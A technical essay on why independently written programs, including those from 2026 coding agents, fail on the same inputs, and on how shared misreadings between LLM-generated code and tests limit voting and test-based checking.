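Individually, the programs were very reliable: six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with a recent repetition. On each of two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so taking the same class can't explain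 them.

Some faults were ordinary slips. One programmer wrote `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, and that program failed 1,297 times. The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the specification required comparisons to six significant digits, and near 0 or 180 degrees the cosines of two different angles can match to six digits. Three points on a line can also form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases.

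About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused this. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips more easily than shared misconceptions. If so, testing each program before comparing it with the others would raise the proportion of shared faults among those that remain.

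Avizienis and several of his former students criticized the result, arguing that a more disciplined process would have eliminated most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They also cite a NASA study that found dependent failures among 20 programs developed in much the way the critics recommended.

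Knight and Leveson count a vote as failed whenever a majority of the versions are wrong, even if their wrong outputs differ. A critic objected that the vote can return a wrong result only when the errors match, since otherwise no output has a majority. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that returns nothing has also failed. That is reasonable for flight control, but a coding tool can often return nothing without much harm. For such a tool, the number of joint failures overstates the number of errors that would go unnoticed.

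### How isolated authors come to fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a specification, and let *θ*(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. Two programs drawn at random both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, *θ* is the failure rate *p* of a typical program, and *θ*² is the rate at which two programs fail together. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

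P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(*θ*).

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only *p*². The variance is zero if every input is equally hard, and positive otherwise. The earlier example of ten tasks, one of them ambiguous, follows the same formula, with tasks in place of inputs.

Suppose that half of all versions fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs and none fail on the rest. A typical version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, a pair of versions would fail together on 0.005², or 0.0025%, of inputs. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs, or 100 times as many.

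For a majority vote among three versions, the failure rate is the average of 3*θ*² − 2*θ*³. In the next table, the failure rate of a single version stays at 0.5% of inputs, and only the concentration of the failures changes.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Versions that fail on a hard input | Both of two fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
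| 1% | 50% | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| 0.625% | 80% | 0.40% | 0.56% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

In the 1% case, voting among three versions is no better than using a single version. When 80% of versions fail on a hard input, the vote is wrong more often than a single version, as with the widely shared misreadings described earlier.

Adding versions helps on inputs that fewer than half of all programs get wrong, but it can take many versions. Eckhardt and Lee calculated an example in which a typical version fails on 0.02% of inputs and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. Five versions would be enough to bring the combined failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes seventeen.

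Aviation aims for failure rates that low, but tests can't confirm them. Even a million tests with no joint failure would only show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about three in a million. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming programs fail independently at this level of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

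### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files, run code and correct its own work. The researchers used 23 models across five agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode) and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), which made 69 configurations. Each was asked to write one program from the original specification. Twelve produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed, and four produced programs that gave a wrong output on at least one of the 200 acceptance tests, which left 48 programs.

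On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently. This ratio of 3.7 is lower than the ratio of about ten in 1986, but each input counts only once, no matter how many programs failed on it.

The totals that Ron and colleagues report are exactly what would result if 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and one other pair shared the remaining 10. The table's 2026 figure for pairs is based on that assumption. The 1986 figures for pairs and voting triples follow from Knight and Leveson's counts.

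| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs with joint failures, expected | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs with joint failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Failures per million, average program | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures per million, average pair | 13 | 57 |
| Failures per million, average voting triple | 37 | 131 |

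The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but their failures overlapped more. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures by a factor of about 19 for the students' programs in 1986 and about 3 for the agents' in 2026. The comparison covers only one specification, with one program per configuration. The specification has also been public for forty years, so the models may have learned from some of the same solutions.

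The shared mistake came mainly from conditions 9 and 14 of the specification, which both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has radius 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

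Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This is hard to accept for the circle, because the condition that the points can be "contained within or on a circle" is clear enough. The 18 programs probably share a tempting geometric shortcut rather than a misreading.

Conditions 3 and 10 are better examples of ambiguity. They concern the angle at a point, which a program can measure on either side. One reading compares an angle with slightly less than 180 degrees, and the other compares the angle on the opposite side with slightly more than 180. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but after rounding to six digits they can give different answers in borderline cases. Programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the reference program for this reason.

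**Voting still helped.** Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for triples, and 68% of triples never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Most of that reduction comes from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the failures. In a triple, the other two members nearly always outvote it. Without that program, the mean would fall from about 173 to about 123. The shared mistake is harder to outvote. It appears in 37.5% of the programs, in at least two members of 31% of triples, and in at least three members of 27% of groups of five. A vote among all 48 would return the right output every time, because 30 programs get the circle right.

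### Twelve models and 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covers many more problems and simpler programs. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty in C, C++, Java, Python and Rust. The three prompts were a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. With five samples for each combination of model, language and prompt, each problem had 900 programs. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2, but none of the largest frontier models.

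The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Another 40% passed every test, and 19% passed the basic tests but failed something else. To measure how far the failures of two such programs overlap, suppose that they fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests and that *O* of those failures are on the same tests. If the failures fell at random, the expected overlap would be *E* = *F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T*. The co-failure score is

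*Z* = (*O* − *E*) / *s*, where *s*² = *F*₁ *F*₂ (*T* − *F*₁)(*T* − *F*₂) / (*T*² (*T* − 1)).

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the overlap under independence. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, the expected overlap is 0.9 and *s* is 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, the score is (3 − 0.9) / 0.7 = 3. If they share only one failure, the score is about 0.14.

On ordinary inputs, with ten tests per problem, the average score was 2.04, and 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average was 3.39, and 72% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would predict. Part of the rise in the score occurs because its maximum, the square root of *T* − 1, increases with the number of tests, *T*. The maximum is 3 for ten tests but about 4.4 for the edge cases, which averaged 20.6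 per problem. The average scores are about 68% and 77% of these maximums.

The baseline treats all tests as equally hard, which Nogueira and colleagues list as a limitation. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, though, programs fail together because difficulty varies, so the resulting overlap limits voting as much as any other.

Voting improved reliability only slightly, from an average of 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. A group of versions counted as correct on a problem if a majority of its members passed every individual test. The absolute figures should be treated with caution, because only about 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests were fully correct. The 0.88 is presumably higher because it averages over problems instead of programs.

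Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much reliability each group would have gained if its versions had failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of that gain, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the versions came from one model, the shares were only 27% and 24%.

The researchers then read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems. Even programs that failed on different tests often shared the same underlying fault. On one problem about whether values on a grid are connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs relied on overall properties, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values were. On another problem, many programs used a slow loop where a direct calculation would have worked, so they ran out of time on the same large inputs.

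### Two standards of comparison

Ron et al. and Nogueira et al. both found dependent failures, and both found that voting helped on average. Ron et al. present their results as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, while Nogueira et al. conclude that current models fall short of the independence it requires.

Much of the difference comes from what each study compares the vote with. Ron and colleagues compare it with an average single program, which is the right standard for a user who has several programs and can't tell which is best. Nogueira and colleagues compare it with what independent versions would achieve, and also with the best single model. Voting did not beat the best single model. The most reliable mixed pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS-120B alone reached 0.98.

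The single bad program in the agents' experiment also makes the gains from voting in the two studies look more different than they are. Without it, voting among three programs reduces failures by 29%. In the other study, using five versions reduced the share of problems not fully solved from 12% to 9%, or by about a quarter. One study counts inputs and the other counts whole problems, but neither result suggests that a small vote removes most errors; it mainly protects a user from an unusually bad program.

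### Which kinds of diversity help

Eckhardt and Lee's formula also shows what mixing models could achieve. If the two programs come from different models, with average failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, they fail together at the rate

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂).

The covariance is positive if both models' programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if each model's programs tend to fail where the other's succeed. Suppose each model's programs fail half the time on 1% of inputs and never on the others. They fail together on 0.25% of inputs if it is the same 1% for both models, and never if the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap.

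Nogueira and colleagues' results show how much each kind of variety achieved in practice, as a share of the gain that independence would have allowed.

| What varies | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

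Mixing models helped most. For each of the twelve models, a group of three versions achieved a larger share of the possible gain when it combined that model with others than when it used that model alone. The gain also depended on which models were combined. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest co-failure score of any pair, 0.80, and achieved 0.69 of the possible gain with five versions. Ministral 3 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, two of the weaker models, did worse with five versions than a single program would on average.

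Changing the language helped less. In the agents' experiment, 419 inputs caused joint failures within each of the three languages, and many programs in different languages failed on the same inputs. This makes sense for a geometric mistake, which is as easy to make in Rust as in Pascal. However, *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of 86,726 generated programs that failed to compile or crashed, found that the types of error varied strongly between languages and between models. But these failures are easy to detect without a second program, so this variety does little to expose wrong outputs that look plausible.

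Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for something unconventional. Programs from different models looked much less alike than programs from the same model, but they still tended to fail on the same tests, so different-looking code was not a reliable sign of different behaviour.

**Changing the agent system** had at most a small effect on whether programs failed together. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of same-system pairs and 55% of different-system pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The systems differed more clearly in quality, as all 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests had no failures, while each of the other four systems produced at least one faulty program. Because each system ran its own set of models, the experiment can't separate the effect of the system from that of the models.

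Models from different companies may also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

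Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures, but the two studies measure different things. When weak models guess on multiple-choice questions, they pick wrong answers almost at random, so their errors look unrelated to other models' errors. Weak models that write slow code all fail the same large tests, a fault that stronger models avoid. Kim and colleagues also count only identical wrong answers, while the co-failure score counts any two failures on the same test, even if the outputs differ. Neither study shows how similar the errors of the best models of late 2026 are. A team that wants to combine models can measure how often they fail together on tasks with trusted tests, and check whether the combination does better than its best member.

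## When a program and its tests share the same error

Programs by different authors often fail on the same inputs, and a program and its tests can share an error for the same reasons. The risk is greater when one model writes both. In an invented example, 70% of a model's programs are correct, 15% contain a coding slip and 15% are based on a misreading of the task. The model's own tests catch most of the slips but usually repeat the misreadings.

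| Kind of program | Share of all programs | Chance of passing the tests | Share of all programs that are of this kind and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Contains a slip | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Contains a misreading | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |

Of all the programs, 78% pass, and about 81% of those are correct (63 / 78). The tests help, since only 70% of all the programs are correct. But nine out of ten wrong programs that pass contain a misreading. The next table shows what better tests could achieve without rejecting more correct programs.

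| Improvement | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| Tests catch every slip | 82% |
| Tests catch half of the misreadings that now pass | 88% |
| Tests catch every misreading | 98% |

More tests from the same source mostly catch slips, which were already a small part of the problem. Tests can catch misreadings only if they reflect a different understanding of the task.

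### Tests written after the code

A test writer that sees the program can copy its errors, including errors the test writer wouldn't have made on its own. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in an experiment at the University of Luxembourg, reported in *On the risk of coding before testing*.

They first collected faulty programs. Five models (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini) each wrote ten programs per task for HumanEval+, MBPP and the full BigCodeBench. The researchers ran the programs against the benchmarks' own tests and kept those that returned at least one wrong output. They dropped programs that crashed or failed more than half of the tests, because those faults would be too easy to find. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

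The models then wrote tests under seven conditions:

- **Description only:** the model received the task description in a new conversation.
- **Description and program:** it also received the faulty program.
- **Program only:** it received the faulty program without the description.
- **Three prompting techniques:** the model saw the program and either summarised it first, reasoned step by step, or checked and corrected its own draft tests.
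- **Coding session:** one conversation contained the request, the faulty program as the model's answer, and then a request for tests.

The models could repair tests that didn't compile, but they got no feedback on whether the program passed. A test suite detected a fault if at least one of its tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference program.

Tests generated from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests generated in the coding session detected about 14%. The gap appeared in all five models and ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama to 17.7 for GPT-4.1 mini. None of the prompting techniques closed it, and tests generated with each technique detected, on average, 13 to 16 percentage points fewer faults than tests generated from the description alone.

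When the models had the program, removing the description lowered detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. This suggests that the models inferred the expected behaviour mainly from the code.

On MBPP, Konstantinou and colleagues repeated the experiment with three weakened versions of each description, one of which used vaguer words. Tests generated from these versions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests generated from the description and the faulty program together.

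### Why most faults still went undetected

The tests written in the coding session missed 86 of every 100 faults. When the test writer had never seen the code, the tests caught 11 of those 86 but missed the other 75.

This is partly because the researchers kept the hardest fault for each task, so detection would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. None of the five models was among the strongest available in 2026, either.

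The number of tests and their coverage don't explain the differences between conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its own drafts and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set detected more faults. In nearly every condition, the tests ran more than 90% of the lines of code.

Wrong expected outputs are a more likely cause. Konstantinou and colleagues also recorded how often a test triggered a fault, meaning that the faulty program and the reference gave different outputs on the test's input. Tests generated from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. The other tests also triggered faults, but their expected outputs were too often wrong to reveal them.

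There are two ways a test can trigger a fault without detecting it. Suppose the faulty program returns 2 for [1,2,3,4] and the reference returns 2.5. If the test expects 2, it shares the faulty program's error, and that program passes. If the test expects 3, it has a different error, and both programs fail. The triggering rate combines the two cases, so the experiment doesn't show how many faults went undetected because of shared errors.

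There is still good reason to expect many shared errors, because every fault came from a task that a model had got wrong at least once, so the sample favours tasks that are easy to misread. A test writer with only the description faces the same difficulty as the programmer. The reference program may also sometimes follow one reading of an ambiguous description while the tests follow another, and such tests can't count as detecting a fault.

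The experiment included only faulty programs, so it doesn't measure false rejections.

### Keeping the code and tests apart

Errors can also pass from tests to code, because a programmer who sees a wrong test can write code to satisfy it. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes CycleGen, a system that blocks both routes. CycleGen writes programs for programmable logic controllers, the computers that run industrial machinery.

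A model first writes up to six test cases from the requirements, and the system locks them before any code exists. The same model then writes five programs in a separate context, without access to the tests. Each program that doesn't compile gets one repair attempt. The system runs the programs on the tests and returns the one with the best results, even if that program fails some tests.

Chen, Hu and colleagues write that generating code and tests in separate contexts "controls information flow, not semantic independence". Both contexts use the same model and requirements, so the same misunderstanding can still appear in the code and in the expected outputs.

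Across 301 tasks and eight models, CycleGen raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%, but most of the gain came from generating five programs and repairing them. Using the tests to choose a program, instead of taking the first one that compiled, added 1.6 points. It turned 49 wrong results into correct ones and 10 correct results into wrong ones, a net gain of 39. A perfect selector would have gained 108 correct results from the same programs. In 21 cases, the system returned a wrong program because it passed more test cases than a correct one.

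In a smaller evaluation on 24 tasks, 84% of the checks in 138 usable test suites matched the reference program, but that program fully passed only 75 of the suites. Nearly half of the suites would have rejected a correct program if CycleGen had required a perfect score.

### Giving the test writer explicit rules

Hiding the code prevents copying, but the test writer still has to guess any behaviour the request leaves out. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested the effect of giving the test writer the missing information.

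Their main experiment used eight small Python tasks, including finding the median of a list. Each task had a short request that left out some edge cases, a list of rules that covered them, and a hidden test suite the researchers wrote by hand. The four rules for the median were to sort first, return the middle value for an odd count, return the average of the two middle values for an even count, and raise an error for an empty list.

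For each task, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three programs from the request alone. Of these 48 programs, 30 failed the hidden tests. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the tests without seeing the programs, and a model used any failing tests to repair the code. There were as many tests as rules, except in one condition that had twice as many.

| What the test writer received | Wrong programs detected, out of 30 | Programs correct after repair |
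|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0 | 38% |
| Request only, twice as many tests | 3 | 42% |
| Request, with an instruction to list the required behaviours first | 2 | not reported |
| Request, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 | 60% |
| Request and the rules as a paragraph | 27 | not reported |
| Request and the rules as a list, one test per rule | 30 | 100% |

The content of the rules made most of the difference. Tests planned without the rules caught almost nothing, and turning the paragraph into a list added only three detections. The rules also helped with repairs. The tests from the edge-case instruction detected 18 wrong programs, but the repair step fully fixed only 11 of them. With one test per rule, it fixed all 30.

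Property-based tests written from the request alone detected 28 of the 30 wrong programs. However, 2 of the 15 sets of properties rejected the reference program because they required an error for the Roman numeral IIII, which the rules allow.

False rejections fell as well. On three further tasks, tests from the edge-case instruction wrongly rejected correct code 33% of the time, compared with 0% for tests from the rules. This difference depends on a single function call in a task to convert a positive integer to a spreadsheet column name. All three test suites for that task required an error for 0, where the reference returns an empty string. Those were the only wrong expectations among 36, so the 33% seems to reflect one task out of three. The request didn't define what should happen for 0, so the test writer had guessed, and a user might prefer the error.

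Haeri and Ghelichi found larger differences when they used existing software as the reference. On functions from Python's standard library, tests without rules rejected correct code 68% of the time, and tests with rules never did.

### Whether the rules give away the hidden tests

An obvious objection is that the rules leak the answers. If a rule requires an error for an empty list and the hidden suite checks for that error, the test writer has been told part of what it will be judged on.

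Haeri and Ghelichi give three replies. First, the test writer used for comparison is also told to check invalid inputs and edge cases. Second, the hidden suite is broader than the rules, and tests written from the rules can miss wrong programs. On four new tasks, they detected only 9 of 12. One rule required a chunk size of at least 1, and the test writer tried 0, which already caused an error, but missed the bug at −1. Third, although nobody doubted that a specification helps, the experiment measures how much and shows that detection can rise while false rejections fall.

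These replies answer only part of the objection. The baseline test writer is told that edge cases matter but not how the program should handle them, and the same researchers wrote the rules and the hidden suite. Six tasks provide a better answer because their edge cases come from published standards, such as the checksum for book numbers. On these tasks, tests written from the rules detected every wrong program, while tests written from the edge-case instruction detected 32%.

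The experiment mainly shows the value of knowing the intended behaviour, which is missing when a program and its tests share a misreading. Someone still has to supply that knowledge. When a model derived the rules from the request by itself, only part of the benefit remained, because the model restated the ordinary behaviour and missed the unstated edge cases.

Removing the rules about invalid inputs cut detection from 30 to 6. Adding a rule that described the buggy behavior as correct gave 15 of 87 tests wrong expected results, but detection stayed at 30 because the correct rule was still in the list and its test caught the bug. If the wrong rule had replaced the correct one, the program and the test could have shared the error.

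The benefit is also limited to behaviour the request leaves out. On eight tasks where the algorithm was the difficult part, the models made no errors in 45 programs, so the tests had nothing to find. The advantage also disappeared on HumanEval+.

### Revising code and tests against each other

Repairing code to pass incorrect tests can create a shared error. One of Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks was to format a duration, and the rules required "1h" for one hour. Tests written without the rules expected "1h 0m 0s", and the repair step changed the code to match. Some systems revise both the code and the tests in a loop, using only the results of running the tests on the code.

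**CoSPlay**, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *CoSPlay*, starts with 16 programs and 16 tests. It keeps a test only if at least three out of four attempts to predict its output agree. It then repeats four steps, up to five times:

1. Replace every program that fails all the tests.
2. Find the test that the fewest programs pass, ignoring tests that none pass, and replace it.
3. Find the test that the most programs pass, ignoring tests that all pass, and revise the programs that fail it.
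4. Replace every test that all programs pass or that none pass.

Step 2 targets tests that may agree with a few wrong programs by coincidence. But suppose 12 of the 16 median programs take the lower middle value of an even-length list, and the other 4 are correct. One wrong test expects 2 for [1,2,3,4], and 12 programs pass it. One correct test expects 6.5 for [5,6,7,8], and 4 programs pass it. If every other test uses an odd-length list and all 16 programs pass, step 2 replaces the correct test, and step 3 uses the wrong test to revise the four correct programs. If the revisions succeed, all 16 programs share the misreading.

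From then on, no program would pass a new test that expected 6.5. Hu and colleagues keep such a test in step 1 because it may expose a bug that all the programs share, but step 4 then removes it.

They expect the loop to help when a model is strong enough that correct programs pass more tests than wrong ones, but makes errors that revision can fix. If the model is too weak for the task, wrong tests and programs reinforce each other. If it is very strong, little remains to improve. Which case applies can vary by task, because even a generally strong model may misread a particular request most of the time.

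On average across four benchmarks, CoSPlay raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved from 22.1% to 33.2%, and the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3%. But correct tests were not enough to identify correct programs. On competition problems from Codeforces, 85.0% of the final tests were correct, but only 16.8% of the selected programs were.

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between programs and tests to train a model. The model writes eight programs and eight tests per problem, and a rule such as CodeT or B4 selects a group of programs based on which tests each one passes. Training rewards the programs in that group, as well as tests that accept one of those programs and reject slightly altered copies of it.

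If the selected program takes the lower middle value, both the program and a test that expects 2 for [1,2,3,4] earn a reward. Training then makes the misreading more likely on later tasks, whereas an error in CoSPlay affects only the current task.

Fan and colleagues found that, with a fixed selection rule, the share of selected programs that failed the official tests fluctuated during training and sometimes rose. They call this selector drift. To counter it, before each training step they try 80 settings of B4 on ten problems with trusted solutions and tests, then adopt the setting that selects the largest number of correct programs.

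With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, average performance on code benchmarks rose from 34.7% to as much as 39.8% without trusted problems, and to 42.2% with them. When only the programmer was trained, judged by tests from the same model, the average fell to between 31.1% and 32.9%. The ten trusted problems show how far to trust agreement in general, but they can't reveal a misreading of another problem.

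**BACE** uses trusted examples from the task itself. Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, assign each program and each generated test a probability of being correct, starting at 20%. If a program passes a test whose probability of being correct is *b*, the program's odds of being correct are multiplied by

(*b* + *α*(1 − *b*)) / (*βb* + *γ*(1 − *b*)).

The numerator is the chance that a correct program would pass, and the denominator is the chance that an incorrect one would. A correct program always passes a correct test and passes a wrong test with probability *α* = 0.1. An incorrect program passes a correct test with probability *β* = 0.2 and a wrong test with probability *γ* = 0.25. Passing a test that is probably wrong (*b* = 0.2) multiplies the odds that the program is correct by only 1.17, while passing one that is probably correct (*b* = 0.9) multiplies them by 4.4. BACE updates the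 probability that each test is correct in the same way, based on which programs pass it, and a model keeps revising both the programs and the tests.

BACE uses the one to three worked examples in the task description as anchors, fixing their probability of being correct at 100%. Passing one anchor raises a program's probability of being correct from 20% to 56%, and failing one drops it to zero. BACE applies the anchors first, so programs that fail them can't raise the probability of wrong tests.

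The choice of anchor can decide the outcome. Suppose that, of ten programs that compute a median, seven return the lower of the two middle values and three are correct. With the formulas at full strength, one round of updates gives these probabilities for the two generated tests from the CoSPlay example.

| Anchor | Wrong test ([1,2,3,4] → 2) | Correct test ([5,6,7,8] → 6.5) |
|---|---|---|
| [3,1,2] → 2 | 99.6% | 3.6% |
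| [2,4,6,8] → 5 | 0.4% | 95.8% |

All ten programs pass the first anchor, so the majority determines which test BACE treats as correct. The second anchor eliminates the seven programs based on the misreading, and the remaining three are enough to identify the correct test.

Silva and Perera argue that a wrong program is unlikely to pass both the anchors and the trusted tests, because there are more ways to be wrong than right. CodeT makes the same assumption. The assumption fails when the program and the tests share a misreading that no anchor exposes.

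On 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems, BACE raised the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B from 57.5% to 72.5%. On the 37 hardest, the success rate was 41.4% when BACE revised programs using the anchors alone, and 49.6% when it also used and revised generated tests. The difference is about three problems, and results varied by four to six points between runs. Every version that used generated tests also had the anchors, so the experiment doesn't show how much the anchors contribute. Silva and Perera leave testing a version without anchors to future work.

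### Which errors each remedy removes

| Remedy | Errors it can remove | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the program from the test writer | Slips and misreadings copied from the code | Misreadings that the test writer makes on its own |
| Use another model for the tests | Misreadings peculiar to the first model | Misreadings common to both models |
| Give the test writer explicit rules | Misreadings of behaviour that the rules cover | Errors due to missing or wrong rules |
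| Have a person confirm a few examples | Misreadings that change the output on those inputs | Errors that appear only on other inputs |

Hiding the program takes almost no effort, since it only requires generating the tests in a new conversation or before the code. The Luxembourg results support doing this by default, but they also show that most of the difficult faults remain.

The evidence for using another model is weaker. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiments, Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tests for programs from three models. With the edge-case instruction, its tests detected 11 of 15 wrong programs from the smaller Haiku 4.5, 7 of 15 from Sonnet itself, and 2 of 11 from the larger Opus 4.8. Haiku's errors may have been easier to find. The result for Opus suggests that a separate test writer can miss most of a stronger model's remaining errors, even though it never sees the code. With the rules,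 Sonnet's tests detected all 41 wrong programs.

Rules and confirmed examples add information from outside the models, so they can correct a misreading that every model shares. They also require a person who knows what the program should do. Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks needed only about five rules each, but the few that a model tended to omit from its own drafts were the ones that caught the bugs.

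A confirmed example is easier to provide than a full set of rules, but its input has to produce different outputs under the correct reading and the misreading, as [2,4,6,8] does for the median.

A system can look for such an input by comparing candidate programs, but this works only if at least one candidate is based on a different reading of the task. If each of ten programs has an independent 90% chance of containing the same misreading, all ten will contain it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and comparing them will reveal no input to ask about. It is therefore safer to also ask the user about standard edge cases, such as an empty list, a single element and a list of even length, even when all the candidates agree.
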